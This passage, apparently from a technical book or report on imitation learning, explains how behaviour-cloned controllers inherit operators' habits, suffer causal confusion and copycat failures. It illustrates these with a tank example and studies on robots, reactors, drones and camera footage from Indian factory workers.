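Lee and colleagues also tested whether a latent action represents a movement. They used recordings of a real robot and versions altered to show a different robot making the same movement. They computed a latent action from an original frame and the next frame of the altered version, then used it to predict what followed the original frame. If the latent action had represented only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot after moving. Instead it looked like the other robot. Image similarity to the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels below its normal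 level, while similarity to the other robot's was only 1.9 decibels below. The latent action therefore contained part of the next image. Nikulin and colleagues had seen no sign of this in their experiments and thought it unlikely with detailed images, but they used a different model and simulated scenes.

Several remedies reduced the problem in Lee and colleagues' experiments. One was to have the model also predict known actions. Another was to compute the latent action from one version of a scene and use it to predict the next frame of another version, so that only what the two versions shared helped the prediction.

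### Filming factory workers

Robot developers are now collecting large amounts of first-person video, much of it in India. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes men handing out head cameras and smart glasses at a textile factory in Karur, where workers fold, check and pack aprons. Objectways, a company with offices in the town, gathers such footage and sells it to AI developers. Dar's *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* mentions workers who wear cameras while stitching fabric, assembling electronics and handling machinery.

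Pay and consent vary among the workers being recorded. One worker told NPR that she earned about $2.60 an hour for recording herself and knew what the footage was for. Another, wearing a camera for the third time, learned its purpose from NPR's reporter. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers’ heads* reports that the Guardian examined six factories in five Indian states and found that workers received no separate pay for the recordings. None of the seven technology firms the newspaper interviewed said it asked workers directly for consent.

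The camera can also change the work it records. A garment worker near Delhi said conversations became quieter once the cameras arrived, and people grew more aware of their pauses and mistakes. Dagens adds that some footage went into productivity reports that ranked workers and estimated their idle time. A worker who expects to be ranked this way may skip a pause they would normally use to check a seam.

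Dar reports that companies in the business say the footage helps robots learn about grip pressure, but an ordinary camera doesn't measure pressure. Soft cloth may wrinkle when squeezed, but a steel plate looks the same whether someone holds it lightly or hard. As with the tank's two valves, different actions can leave the same record.

Knowing the action as well as its result matters when the object changes. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy of Objectways told NPR that American clients want footage from American homes because a robot trained on the steel plates common in India might grip them hard without damage, but would shatter a ceramic plate with the same pressure. Footage from American homes would show people picking up ceramic plates, but not how hard they grip them.

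Video also leaves out what the worker feels by touch. If two aprons stick together, a packer may feel it and separate them, and the film shows the correction without its cause. A model trained to imitate the packer without such signals can learn to rely on the wrong ones. Much of a quality check is invisible too. A worker who inspects an apron and finds nothing wrong can make almost the same movements as one who glances at it while thinking about something else.

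A head camera records where the worker's head points, which is only a rough guide to what the worker is paying attention to. Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *EgoAVFlow* that a robot that imitates a person's viewpoint often fails to keep the important parts of the task in view. Their system predicts how the objects and the robot will move and adjusts the camera to keep those parts visible.

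### A human hand and a robot gripper

A robot could not directly follow even a complete record of a worker's movements. A person has two five-fingered hands, while many industrial robots have a gripper with two parallel jaws. The robot also looks different, so a policy trained on pictures of human hands receives unfamiliar pictures when it controls a robot. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that developers still have to relate filmed human actions to what the particular robot can do.

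In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained robots entirely on first-person video. A person performed each task for 30 minutes while wearing camera glasses that also tracked the hands. The tasks were putting bread on a plate, unstacking and restacking cups, watering flowers with two arms, and turning a crank. Software replaced the human arm in each frame with a drawn gripper, treating the thumb and index finger as its two jaws. It also calculated the position of each hand relative to each object.

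The robot succeeded in 92.5% of trials, with 40 trials per task. A standard method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot and the computer records the commands, reached 51.2%. Part of the reason is that demonstrations by hand were faster, taking about 40 seconds compared with 60 through the robot, and were smoother and more varied. The learning method also explains part of the gap. On the bread task, Wang and colleagues' own method reached 65% with teleoperation data and 95% with human video.

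On the flower-watering task, they measured how much each part of the system contributed.

| What the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images of the person | 7.5% |
| Images with the arm removed and a gripper drawn in | 20% |
| Images of the robot itself | 32.5% |
| Unaltered images, plus hand positions relative to objects | 85% |
| The full system | 95% |

Making the pictures match helped much less than giving the policy the hand's position relative to the tap or the spray head. Even with no visual mismatch, the policy failed two times out of three. The relative position means the same thing for a person and a robot, so it carries over from one to the other.

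Wang and colleagues filmed short, deliberate demonstrations with special glasses, and success fell sharply when they replaced the glasses' hand tracking with estimates from a single camera. Footage from a busy sewing line would be harder to use. The method also assumes that an object doesn't slip or turn in the hand once grasped, and its precision levels off at about 1 centimetre. When the robot runs, the gripper is either open or closed, so the system cannot represent a light grip on a ceramic plate.

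Developers can also supplement robot recordings with human video. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trained a model to predict both the robot's actions and what the scene would look like next. The model can learn the second prediction even from video with no recorded actions. Adding human video improved the robot's performance on tasks unlike those in its training data, and adding more improved it further.

Objectways is trying to reduce the mismatch during recording. NPR watched Objectways employees wear head cameras while using hand-held robot claws to screw bottle lids on and off, about 100 times for each set of recordings. These movements are closer to ones that a robot with similar claws could make. The company would still need a force sensor in the claws to capture how tightly the person squeezes a bottle.

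## Which of the operator's habits does the copy take over?

Even a complete log of readings and valve moves records the operator's slips and habits along with their skill. An operator may nudge the valve too far one minute and not far enough the next. They may also habitually react late, keep the tank cooler than necessary, or leave it alone during meal breaks. Fitting a rule to a long log removes most of the uneven nudges, but the rule still includes the habits.

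### Slips that cancel out

Suppose the tank's operator intends to follow u = −0.8x but misses by about a point each time, as often too high as too low. Each miss shifts the next temperature by half a degree, and later moves gradually correct the shift. Even with no other disturbance, the tank would typically be about 0.6 degrees off target.

Behaviour cloning in effect averages the moves the operator made at similar temperatures, so the operator's misses largely cancel out. After 10,000 readings, the estimated gain would typically be within 0.02 of the true 0.8. A copy with that gain doesn't add misses of its own, and the tank it controls settles at the setpoint.

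A copy can average out the operator's inconsistent actions, which researchers call the clean-up effect. This would explain why an early copy of a pole balancer could control the cart more smoothly than the person it learned from. But cloning doesn't always make control smoother, as Andrej Zalar's jerkier copy showed.

*Imitation Learning from Operator Experiences for a Real time CNC Machine Controller* (2023) reports a similar effect with a computer-controlled cutting machine. Such a machine follows a program, but operators still step in when something unexpected happens, for example by changing the feed rate, the speed at which the tool moves through the material. The researchers logged a five-axis Mazak machine for a month while it made the same part many times. They then trained models to predict the operators' feed rate from sensor data that matched the information the operators had.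 Ensemble methods, which combine many simple models, clearly beat the baseline, and the researchers concluded that the models could remove noisy behaviour from the operators' actions.

A smoother feed rate doesn't prove that the variations were noise. If an operator slowed the tool after hearing it vibrate, and no sensor recorded the sound, the slowdown would look as random as a slip of the hand, and averaging would remove it too. The researchers described their copy as an initial policy and hoped that interactive demonstrations would improve it.

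### Habits that stay

Averaging only removes errors that average to zero. Suppose the operator likes a safety margin and keeps the tank 2 degrees below its setpoint. The policy is then

u = −0.8(x + 2) = −0.8x − 1.6

A copy whose rule can include a constant will learn the −1.6 and, like the operator, keep the tank 2 degrees cool. A longer log makes the estimate of the margin more precise, but doesn't show whether the margin is a needless habit or something the owner would want to keep.

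Pauses don't average out either, even if they are random. If the operator ignores half of the readings and otherwise follows u = −0.8x, the average move at any temperature is −0.4x. The copy learns this average, so it acts at every reading but moves the valve half as far as the operator does when paying attention. If the log also includes the time of day and the operator always takes a break at three in the morning, a flexible model could learn not to move the valve at that time.

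When an operator reacts late, the copy can learn to react too weakly. Suppose the operator always responds to the previous reading instead of the current one. After a sudden disturbance of 5 degrees, the tank stays at 5 for another step, then goes to 3, 1 and −0.2. If the copy receives only the current temperature, least squares gives it a gain of about 0.57, so it responds at once but too gently. If it also receives the previous temperature, it can reproduce the delay exactly.

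Some models carry information forward from earlier readings. *Automatic Synthesis of Recurrent Neurons for Imitation Learning From CNC Machine Operators* used an evolutionary algorithm to design the units of a recurrent network that imitated operators' adjustments to feed rate and spindle speed. This memory helps if the operator was following a trend over several readings, and it also lets the copy imitate the operator's delays.

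The copy can take over a shift's preference for one control over another in the same way. If the night shift always cools the tank by opening the cooling-water valve, a copy trained on its records will do so even when closing the steam valve would cool the tank enough and save steam.

### Two operators in one log

Plants run around the clock, so a log usually mixes several people's work. Suppose two operators each face the same disturbance, which leaves the tank 5 degrees too hot. One has a gain of 0.4 and the other a gain of 1.2.

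| Operator | Gain | Deviation at successive readings | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.4 | 5, 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.0, … | 69.4 |
| Faster | 1.2 | 5, 2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, … | 29.8 |

It would be natural to expect a copy trained on both records to have a gain of 0.8, halfway between the two. But least squares weights each operator's gain by the sum in the last column:

(0.4 × 69.4 + 1.2 × 29.8) / (69.4 + 29.8) = 0.64

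The slower operator supplies 70% of the weight because their tank's temperature stays far from the setpoint for longer. The faster operator's good control soon brings the temperature close to the setpoint, where the readings provide little evidence of the operator's gain.

The copy needs six steps to bring the tank within half a degree of the setpoint, compared with three for the faster operator and eleven for the slower one. Recording both operators for longer would not change the gain of 0.64. To get 0.8, the engineer could either record about 2.3 times as many disturbances from the faster operator or fit each operator's gain separately and average the two.

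In this example, a compromise does no harm, since any gain between 0.4 and 1.2 brings the tank back to its setpoint. But suppose the steam valve rattles whenever it is between 3 and 5 points below its usual opening. The slower operator first closes the valve by 2 points, which stops short of that range, and the faster operator first closes it by 6 points, which goes past it. Their later moves are all smaller than 3 points, so neither operator makes the valve rattle. The copy makes the valve rattle because it first closes it by 3.2 points.

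Each operator had a sound way to handle the disturbance, but the average of their moves was one that both had avoided. Training a separate copy for each operator would avoid this problem, which is another reason to keep people's data apart, as the researchers did with their three pilots in the flight simulator. A model could also represent the two moves as separate possibilities and choose one instead of averaging them.

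### A sluggish copy of a mixed group

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London and Shell tested what happens when a copy learns from many controllers of uneven quality. They simulated a reactor that turns a monomer into a polymer. A chemical called an initiator starts the reaction, which gives off heat, and a cooling jacket removes the heat. Every half hour, the controller can change the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. If the reactor reaches about 365 kelvin (92°C), the reaction can run away.

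The controller had three tasks. At start-up, it had to raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kilograms per cubic metre while holding the reactor at 350 kelvin. In a downward grade change, it had to lower the concentration to 90 kilograms per cubic metre and raise the temperature to 355 kelvin to make a different product. The upward grade change was the reverse.

The teachers were standard automatic controllers, not people. Each reacted to the current deviation and the accumulated past deviation, and the researchers drew the strength of both reactions at random from a tenfold range. They recorded 100 runs of 100 hours for each job. With cautious settings, the reactor didn't reach its target within the 100 hours, while aggressive settings risked a runaway during start-up or the downward change.

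A neural network then learned to predict the controllers' actions. In the upward change, its control was smoother than theirs, without most of their erratic movements, which is broadly consistent with the clean-up effect. But it also corrected the polymer concentration slowly, leaving it below target for longer than in the training data.

The table gives each method's average score. For each job, the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

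| Controller | Start-up | Downward change | Upward change | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Copy | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Copy with corrections | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| IQL with corrections | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The copy beat its teachers' average on two of the three jobs and did far worse on the third. The scoring helps explain how it could do so badly without losing control of the reactor. In the upward change, a controller can earn only about 15 points in total for closing the gap, but up to 10 points every half hour for staying very close to both targets. A copy that drifts towards the target and stops just outside the bonus range therefore earns almost nothing.

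Durkin and colleagues think the copy was probably slow because slow-reacting behaviour dominated the training data. The tank example shows how this could happen: slow controllers spend longer away from the target, even when fast and slow settings are drawn with equal probability, as they were here. This can't be the whole explanation, because the data for the other two jobs came from the same mixture. The researchers suggest that bad timing matters less for the downward change. They had described the upward change as comparatively simple, because it lowers the temperature.

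The first remedy corrected the copy's actions while it ran, without changing the copy itself. A second network learned to predict how far the reactor would be from its targets after each possible action. At every step, the program shifted the copy's action in the direction that reduced the predicted deviation. This raised the upward-change score from 4.7 to 66.9 but caused some overshoot.

This second network was designed so that its predicted cost had a single lowest point in any given situation. An ordinary network predicted the cost much more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but gave less reliable directions for the corrections.

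### Learning from what happened next

The log also shows what followed each action, which makes it possible to favour the actions that worked. Implicit Q-learning estimates how much reward each recorded action led to, and compares this with an estimate near the top of what the recorded actions achieved in similar situations. It then clones the record, but gives each action a weight of

exp(β × (estimated value of the action − estimated value of the situation))

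where a larger β favours the better actions more strongly. If β is 0, every action counts equally and the method is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the tank, when the temperature is 5 degrees too hot, the two operators close the valve by 2 and 6 points. If the larger move earned nine times the weight of the smaller one, the weighted average would be 5.6 points, close to the faster operator's choice.

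The designer still has to choose the reward. Suppose the penalty for each step is x² + cu², where c is the weight on moving the valve. The faster operator has the lower total penalty when c is below 1.25. When c is above 1.25, the slower operator does, and the method would learn from the same log to avoid the faster operator's moves. Implicit Q-learning can remove a slow reaction only if the designer's formula penalizes slowness heavily enough and someone in the log reacted faster.

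Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) developed *HOFLON* because start-ups and grade changes depend on a small group of expert operators, many of whom are retiring. The system learns two models from the log instead of cloning actions. The first, called a critic, estimates the future reward of taking a given action and then continuing as the past operators or controllers would have done. The second, an autoencoder, compresses each recorded pair of situation and action into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the pair from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the pair is unlike anything in the log.

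At each step, HOFLON searches for the action with the highest value of

forecast reward − penalty for unfamiliarity − penalty for an abrupt change

The method chooses again at every step, so it can combine a fast opening from one recorded run with a careful finish from another. The researchers tested it on start-ups of the same type of reactor, again with data from 100 randomly tuned controllers.

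| Method | Average total reward | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded controllers | 10,135 | 1,561 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 | 86 |
| HOFLON | 13,044 | 139 |

On average, HOFLON scored higher than the best start-up in the data. Implicit Q-learning did little better than the recorded average, although in the July study it had come close to the best recorded run. The two studies used different reward formulas and kinds of model, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

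HOFLON's second test, on a simulated paper machine, shows how much its results depend on the designer's priorities. The machine had to switch to a much heavier paper with more mineral filler. HOFLON controlled the filler and moisture better than the recorded controllers did, but the paper's weight somewhat worse. The researchers say this followed from how much importance they had given each property, and that a plant with different economics could choose differently. An operator might have had a good reason to protect the paper's weight at the expense of moisture, but this formula would have counted that choice as a fault.

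### Staying close to the recordings

In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) examined what the penalty for unfamiliar actions contributes. They also built a successor to HOFLON that replaces both models with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each forecast. The new controller maximises the forecast minus κ times the uncertainty, and keeps the small penalty for abrupt changes. They ran each version 15 times on the reactor start-up and counted any run with a total reward below 6,000 as a failure.

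| Version | Failed start-ups | Median reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOFLON without the unfamiliarity penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 |
| HOFLON | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 |
| Successor, ignoring uncertainty (κ = 0) | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 |
| Successor, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 |

The recorded controllers had always kept the coolant between about 340 and 344 kelvin. In the 13 failed runs of the successor, the controller set it to 400 kelvin, the highest value allowed, and the reaction ran away. The model had no data for coolant that hot, so it predicted the average reward from its training records, which made a disastrous action look acceptable. With κ = 3, the large uncertainty counted against that action.

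The test used one simulator and one starting point, and varied only the measurement noise. The researchers had also chosen κ = 3 using the same three noise patterns they reported results on, although with a different version of the model.

That other version, with κ = 1, lost the useful habit of making only small changes to the coolant temperature. It typically changed the temperature by 4.3 kelvin at each step, even after the first 20 hours, whereas the recorded controllers typically changed it by 0.01 kelvin. Its rewards were still high because the reward formula did not penalize changes in coolant temperature, and the separate penalty for abrupt changes was too small to matter.

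Penalising uncertainty protects against such surprises by treating unfamiliar actions as risky. It also preserves habits shared by every operator in the log. If none of the tank's operators ever opened the cooling-water valve, a controller with this penalty would tend to leave it shut, even if opening it would work better.

### Guessing what the operator meant

Many logs have no agreed reward. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, propose a method that needs only the recorded situations and actions. They assume that the teachers all had the same underlying policy in mind and that their mistakes made it look more complicated than it was. For each recorded action, the method considers a range of nearby actions that the teacher might have intended. It then trains a policy to choose confidently within these ranges. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs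 for similar inputs, this training favours a simple rule that passes through as many of the ranges as possible.

In the tank's original log of five readings, the operator's moves all lie within 0.1 points of u = −0.8x. With a range of 0.1 points, that rule fits the whole log and the remaining differences count as slips. With a range of 4 points, the rule "never move the valve" would also fit, because none of the recorded moves was larger than 4. The designer therefore has to choose a range that covers the operator's mistakes without admitting rules that discard the operator's skill.

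For actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend a range of about 0.2 for skilled teachers and up to 0.5 for beginners. They call these figures rules of thumb and warn that a range much larger than the teachers' actual errors can make the result worse than ordinary cloning. Training also takes about five times as long.

The tests used pooled recordings from 20 people who balanced a pole, drove a car through an intersection and raced around a track, all in simulation. They also used an existing set of 300 recordings in which six people of varying skill steered a robot arm to move a can. The method earned higher average rewards than ordinary cloning and three alternatives. It lost its clear advantage when simulated teachers usually acted perfectly but made occasional random errors. In that case, a rival method that favours the most common action sometimes did better, because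 that action was the correct one.

The 20 people were all trying to teach the same thing, which is a reasonable assumption for a racing game but a less safe one for a plant. If one operator is saving steam and another is protecting the product, there may be no single intended policy to recover. With a range of 2 points either way, the two operators who closed the rattling valve by 2 and 6 points would appear to agree on 4, which is in the middle of the settings that make it rattle.

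The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the operators make consistently. If they all keep the tank 2 degrees too cool, every recorded move is 1.6 points lower than it would otherwise be. A rule that includes this 2-degree margin passes through the middle of every range and is just as simple as the rule without it.

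## Why does the copy respond to the wrong signal?

A sluggish or overcautious copy still responds to the temperature, as the operator did. But a copy can also reproduce the recorded moves almost perfectly while responding to something else. This can happen when the log contains both the reading that prompted the operator's move and other signals that merely accompany it, and the copy learns to use one of those other signals. Researchers call this causal confusion. It can also happen when the operator acted on something they heard, felt or knew that isn't in the log. Such a missing influence is called an unobserved confounder.

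### Two rules that fit the same log

Suppose a disturbance leaves the tank 5 degrees too hot and no other disturbance follows. Under the operator's rule, u = −0.8x, the deviation and the valve move each shrink to 60% of their previous size at every step.

| Reading | Deviation (degrees) | Operator's move (points) | −0.8 × deviation | 0.6 × last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
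| 2 | 3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −1.44 | −1.44 | −1.44 |
| 4 | 1.08 | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The rule "repeat 0.6 of the last move" is wrong only at the first reading, so if the log starts at the second reading, both rules fit it equally well. But a copy that repeats 0.6 of its last move never reacts to a fresh disturbance. If its last move was zero, its next move is zero too, and the tank stays 5 degrees too hot.

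Any mixture of the two rules also fits every reading after the first. The table shows what happens after a new disturbance of 5 degrees, depending on how much weight the copy gives to its last move.

| Weight on the last move | First move (points) | Steps until the tank is within half a degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 5 |
| 50% | −2 | 7 |
| 90% | −0.4 | 24 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

A real log contains more disturbances, and each one is evidence against the last-move rule. If disturbances are rare, though, the rule is rarely wrong. It can even fit the log better than the true rule, because the historian's temperatures are slightly inexact while the audit trail records the valve setting exactly.

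### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car. A copy learns to drive from pictures that show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The copy learns to brake when the light is on. This rule closely matches the driver's recorded braking, but when the copy is driving, the light comes on only if it has already braked. A second copy, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, has to use the road and drives well.

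Checking the copy against recordings it hasn't seen doesn't reveal the problem, because the light accompanies braking in those recordings too.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were trained programs rather than people. One set of copies was given the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The other set was given random noise instead of the number, or the unaltered screen. Both sets predicted the expert's actions on new recordings with almost no error. But the copies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

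The researchers had planted the misleading signal in these tests. They also cited an experiment in which nobody had planted one. Wang and others trained two copies to drive in the realistic video game GTA V and gave only one of them the car's recent positions.

| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven, relative to the copy without positions | 54% | 100% |
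| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Recent positions help a driver because they show how fast the car is moving. They also show whether the driver was just braking or accelerating. The collision figures varied a lot between runs, but the distance and the number of interventions showed the same pattern.

### Finding the cause by experiment

Statistical tests on the log are of little help. A standard test checks whether a signal still helps to predict the action once the previous situation and action are known. In the undisturbed tank, the previous temperature and valve move determine the current temperature exactly, so the current temperature adds nothing, and the test would wrongly suggest that the operator wasn't responding to it. De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in the hill-climbing task, where the two signals that caused the expert's actions added 0.013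 and 0.019 bits of information, while the misleading one added 0.027.

The researchers solved this by experiment. Each of n recorded signals either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. The tank has two signals, its temperature and the last valve move, so there are four. Training a separate copy for each combination would soon become impractical as n grows, so the researchers trained a single network for all of them. At each training step, they hid a random selection of signals and included in the network's input which ones were hidden, so the network learned a policy for every combination.

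They then chose between the policies in one of two ways. One was to run the policies and record each run's total score. A regression estimated how much each signal raised the score, and the program tried the promising combinations more often. The other was to ask the expert about the situations in which the policies disagreed most. If the tank is 3 degrees too hot and the last move was −4, both rules give −2.4, so the operator's answer wouldn't help choose between them. If the tank is 5 degrees too hot and the last move was zero, one rule gives −4 and the other gives 0, so a single answer is enough.

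In the hill and hopping-robot tasks, trial runs and asking the expert both identified the right signals. Tens of trial runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance. GAIL, a method that trains a copy until its runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on the hopping robot. Trial runs also helped in all three Atari games, but asking the expert didn't work there.

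The method needs signals it can switch on and off separately. When the researchers blended the hill task's signals so that each number mixed all of them, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. The Atari pictures posed the same problem, so a program first had to compress them into 30 or 50 numbers that were as independent as possible.

In a plant, the bad policies would have to run on live equipment before the program could reject them. Of the tank's four policies, the one that uses only the last move and the one that uses no signals would both leave it hot. Asking operators is safer, as long as they can say what they would do in a situation they aren't facing.

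### Repeating the last action

A copy can find out what the expert just did even without a brake light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A copy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the one when the light changes, but when it drives the car itself, it keeps braking and never leaves the traffic light.

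Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expected it to arise when an expert's successive actions are similar and the copy can work out the previous action from its recent observations. Both conditions are common in plants, where valves move slowly and a copy may need several readings to recognise a trend.

The experiments used six simulated robots. A single observation showed the copies the positions of the joints but not their speeds, which were also important. Two observations in a row revealed both the speeds and the previous action. The copies with two observations became more repetitive than the experts. On the hopping robot, a program that predicted each action from the previous nine had about one-eighth as much error when predicting the copy's actions as when predicting the expert's. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action instead of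 bending. Some copies controlling the "half-cheetah", a two-legged running robot, never started to move.

The remedy was to remove the unwanted information during training. One network summarised the observations and a second turned the summary into an action. A third predicted the previous action from the summary, and training penalised the first network whenever the prediction was correct.

Removing all information about the previous action from the summary would also have removed the temperature, because in the undisturbed tank the last move can be inferred from the temperature. Wen and colleagues therefore also gave the third network the expert's current action, so that the penalty applied only to information about the previous action that the current action didn't already reveal. The remedy depends on recordings in which the expert sometimes changes course, because in a completely undisturbed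 log the current move always reveals the last one and the penalty has no effect.

The table gives the average score of each copy. The remedy also includes a limit on how much information the summary can hold.

| Simulated robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
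| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

The remedy improved the score on every robot, though the humanoid still scored far below its expert. On the hopper, a version without the information limit was about ten times worse than the ordinary copy at predicting the expert's actions, but scored more than twice as high. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the copy works from images.

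### Recording where the expert looks

When the input is a picture, an eye tracker can show which parts of it the expert used. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator for 71 minutes. For each image, the researchers turned the gaze points recorded around that moment into a map that is bright where the person was looking. During training, a penalty pushed the copy's image network to be most active in the same places. The copy does not need an eye tracker after training.

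The researchers tested the ordinary games and versions that displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Gaze raised scores by an average of 13% over plain cloning in the ordinary games and 27% in the altered ones. Combining it with another gaze-based method raised these gains to 23% and 33%. In the driving simulator, gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

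Gaze data doesn't fully restore the copy's performance. In 11 of the 15 games, the copy trained with gaze on the altered screen still scored lower than a plain copy on the ordinary screen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. Gaze shows where the person looked, but a misleading signal can come from how the right object changes from one frame to the next. A control-room operator may correctly watch the temperature curve, but the curve also shows the effect of the last valve move.

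Eye tracking also relies on people looking only at what matters. The researchers acknowledge that experts get distracted, and they discarded recordings in which the person was distracted or performed poorly. Data from a plant operator on a night shift would be messier.

### Learning to ignore clutter

Researchers have also applied the method of testing combinations of signals to more complex robots. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated two-armed robot that had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay in the same places on the table in every training recording but were absent during the test.

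An ordinary copy completed 89% of the transfers with the extra cubes present and 23% without them. Without the extra cubes, it still touched the red cube 87% of the time but often failed to lift it or hand it over.

Chen and colleagues added random signal hiding to this copy, then used trial runs to search for the best combination. The copy they found this way completed 96% of the transfers with the extra cubes and 82% without them, whereas a randomly chosen combination completed only 48% without them. De Haan and colleagues had required the signals to be independent of one another, but Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that they need not be. This matters for camera images, because the network in this experiment described each picture with 153,600 numbers that nobody had separated into meaningful parts.

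Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes during training worked even better when tables with few cubes were as common as tables with many. The copy trained this way completed 91% of the transfers on the emptier table. But this method requires new demonstrations, and someone has to guess what will change. The extra cubes in the original recordings never moved, so their positions gave no information about where the red cube was. The ordinary copy may have failed partly because its training included no nearly empty tables, rather than because it treated the cubes as a cause.

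### A drone that copied its own commands

The copycat problem still occurs in recent work. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) trained a copy to fly a simulated drone through a forest from one waypoint to the next. The copy learned from about 5.5 million frames recorded by an expert program that had information the drone lacked. Its inputs were an image with depth, the direction of the goal, and measurements that included its last velocity command. Its typical error on new expert recordings was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

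Lee found out why by swapping one input at a time for the same input from a different moment. As it flew through a forest, the copy relied mainly on the last command and almost ignored the picture and the goal. Swapping the last command changed the copy's command by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the picture or the goal changed it by only 0.01. For comparison, the expert's commands at two such moments typically differed by 1.13 metres per second.

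The obvious fix was to withhold the last command from the copy. The new copy still matched the expert, with a typical error of 0.04 metres per second, but it now copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Swapping that input changed its command by 1.17 metres per second. It failed every mission too, and 70% of its flights crashed, mostly into the ground.

Such a fix can make things worse, as the tank example shows. Suppose an engineer removes the last valve move from the inputs but leaves the last two temperatures. In the undisturbed log, the temperature falls from 5 degrees too hot to 3, a change of −2, and the operator's next move is −2.4. The temperature then changes by −1.2, and the next move is −1.44. So the rule "move the valve by 1.2 times the last change in temperature" also fits the log perfectly. But when a fresh disturbance heats the tank by 5 degrees, this rule opens the valve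 by 6 points. That heats the tank by another 3 degrees, so the rule opens the valve again, and the tank ends up 12.5 degrees too hot. If the last move had stayed among the inputs, even the worst copy would have left the tank only 5 degrees too hot.

Lee then had the expert program provide the correct command in situations the copy itself had flown into. The first version trained this way succeeded in 21% of 180 missions, but on the expert's recordings it still followed the last command and ignored the picture. Two further rounds, with several attempts to remove this shortcut, produced success rates of only 11% to 16%. One attempt withheld both the last command and the velocity. That copy responded to the picture and the goal, but its typical error on the expert's recordings rose to 0.31 metres per second, and it completed about 13% of its missions.

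Lee, who works at the company SLING AI, trained each version only once, so the differences between the later versions may be partly chance. The complete failure of the first copies is harder to explain by chance. Anyone who removes a misleading input should repeat the swap test afterwards, because the copy may rely on another signal that carries the same information.

### When nothing recorded the cause

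Now suppose a pump beside the tank rattles at random in 10% of steps, and the operator closes the valve by an extra 3 points whenever it does. The historian doesn't record sound. Behaviour cloning then learns the average:

u = −0.8x − 0.3

The copy closes the valve by an extra 0.3 points at every step, whether or not the pump is rattling. This is a tenth of the operator's response to a rattle, and it keeps the tank about 0.4 degrees too cool.

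The copy could instead reproduce the mixture by choosing the extra 3 points at random in 10% of steps. Its moves would look like the operator's, but the extra 3 points would coincide with only one rattle in ten.

If the rattle is harmless and the operator merely dislikes the sound, this doesn't matter, because closing the valve at random produces the same mix of temperatures as the operator did. If the rattle means that the pump will break unless someone reduces the steam, the copy leaves the pump unprotected nine times out of ten. The engineer might still be able to fix this from the log if, for example, the rattle sets off an alarm, the operator responds only to the alarm, and the historian stores it. A copy that receives the alarm can then respond at the right moments without hearing the rattle.

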